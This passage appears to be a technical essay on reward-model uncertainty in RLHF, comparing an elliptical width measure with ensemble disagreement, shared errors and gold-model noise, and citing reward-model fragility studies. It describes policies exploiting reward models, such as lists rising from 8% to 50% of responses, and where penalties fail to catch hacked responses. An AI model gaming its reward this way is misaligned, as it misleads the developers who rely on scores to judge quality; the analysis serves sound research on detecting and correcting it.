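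The width would probably have stayed small on responses with lists. The reward models for this task were trained on about 22,000 pairs, so roughly 3,500 of the 44,000 responses contained lists, which is ample coverage of a list feature. The width describes one response at a time, so it does not reflect the rise in the share of responses with lists from 8% to 50%. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so a simple preference for them in the labels does not explain why the reward models favoured them. The researchers did not compute widths, so both predictions are untested.

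Afrin and Shihab show mathematically what disagreement leaves out. Suppose J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error and their expected disagreement are

Var(average error) = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J),

E(disagreement) = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

If five models each have error variance σ² = 1 and their errors are uncorrelated, the average score has an error variance of 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.75, the error variance of the average rises to 0.8 and the disagreement falls to 0.2. More disagreement can therefore go with a smaller error in the average score. In one test on real models, averaging four reward models reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would have.

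These formulas do not apply to the elliptical width, because it does not measure disagreement. A second result does apply. If we add any function h of the response that averages zero to the true quality, and subtract it from every model's error, all scores stay the same, so no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared error. The width cannot reveal it either, because it depends only on features, which h does not change. Finding the error requires evidence from outside the reward models or further assumptions about the true reward.

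If a gold model's scores contain random noise, the noise looks exactly like an error shared by all the proxies, so a large measured error at a small width may be the gold model's own mistake. Two gold models with independent errors can solve this, because the covariance between the proxy errors measured against each of them excludes the noise. But Afrin and Shihab's two reference models had a rank correlation of only 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Exact checks, such as verified answers, are a better reference where they exist.

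*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) used another check, training new policies from scratch against the frozen reward model in simple control tasks where the true reward was known. Learned rewards that had worked for the original policy often failed for a new one. In a small environment with two rooms, reward networks gave spuriously high rewards in places the original policy rarely visited, and averaging five networks removed the failures. Those errors cannot have been common to all five networks, or averaging would have left them in place.

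The same experiments suggest that collecting new labels on policy outputs has limits. In a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues let the original policy train for longer between rounds of data collection. The original policy performed better, but new policies trained on the resulting reward performed worse, because the preference data mostly covered good behaviour and contained little about the transition from bad to good. Developers who label a policy's latest outputs should therefore keep older and worse responses in the dataset. Labels from different people, or from a different process, can correct errors that the original labellers introduced, but not biases that both sets of labels share.

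### Large widths with small errors

The width can also be large when the score is right. Suppose M_D = diag(1001, 1), and the second feature describes an unusual format that doesn't affect quality. With no data about that feature, regularisation keeps its learned weight near zero, which happens to be correct. A response with features (1, 3) then has a width of 3.0 and no error.

Penalizing the width can make the policy prefer a worse response. Suppose this response has a gold reward of 2, and a conventional response has a gold reward of 1 and a width of 0.03. The reward model scores both correctly, but subtracting more than 0.34 times the width from each score ranks the worse response higher. The policy then loses one point of gold reward on every such prompt. Such cases may occur in practice, since Miao and colleagues' plots show some outliers in ordinary features that were not hacked responses.

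Labelling a random sample of the responses with the largest widths directly tests whether larger widths go with larger errors. If the reward model's errors on these responses are no larger than on others, the penalty has no justification. Adding the labelled responses to the preference data also helps correct the widths. For example, adding ten responses with features (1, 3) reduces the width at those features from 3.0 to 0.31.

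Choosing which responses to label by width works best here, because a few labels can be enough to approve a whole format. But it also uses labels on responses that the reward model already scores correctly, while responses with small widths that it scores using wrong weights go unchecked. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to divide it between the widest responses and the highest-scoring ones. With thousands of features, a drifting policy can also keep producing new combinations that the data doesn't cover.
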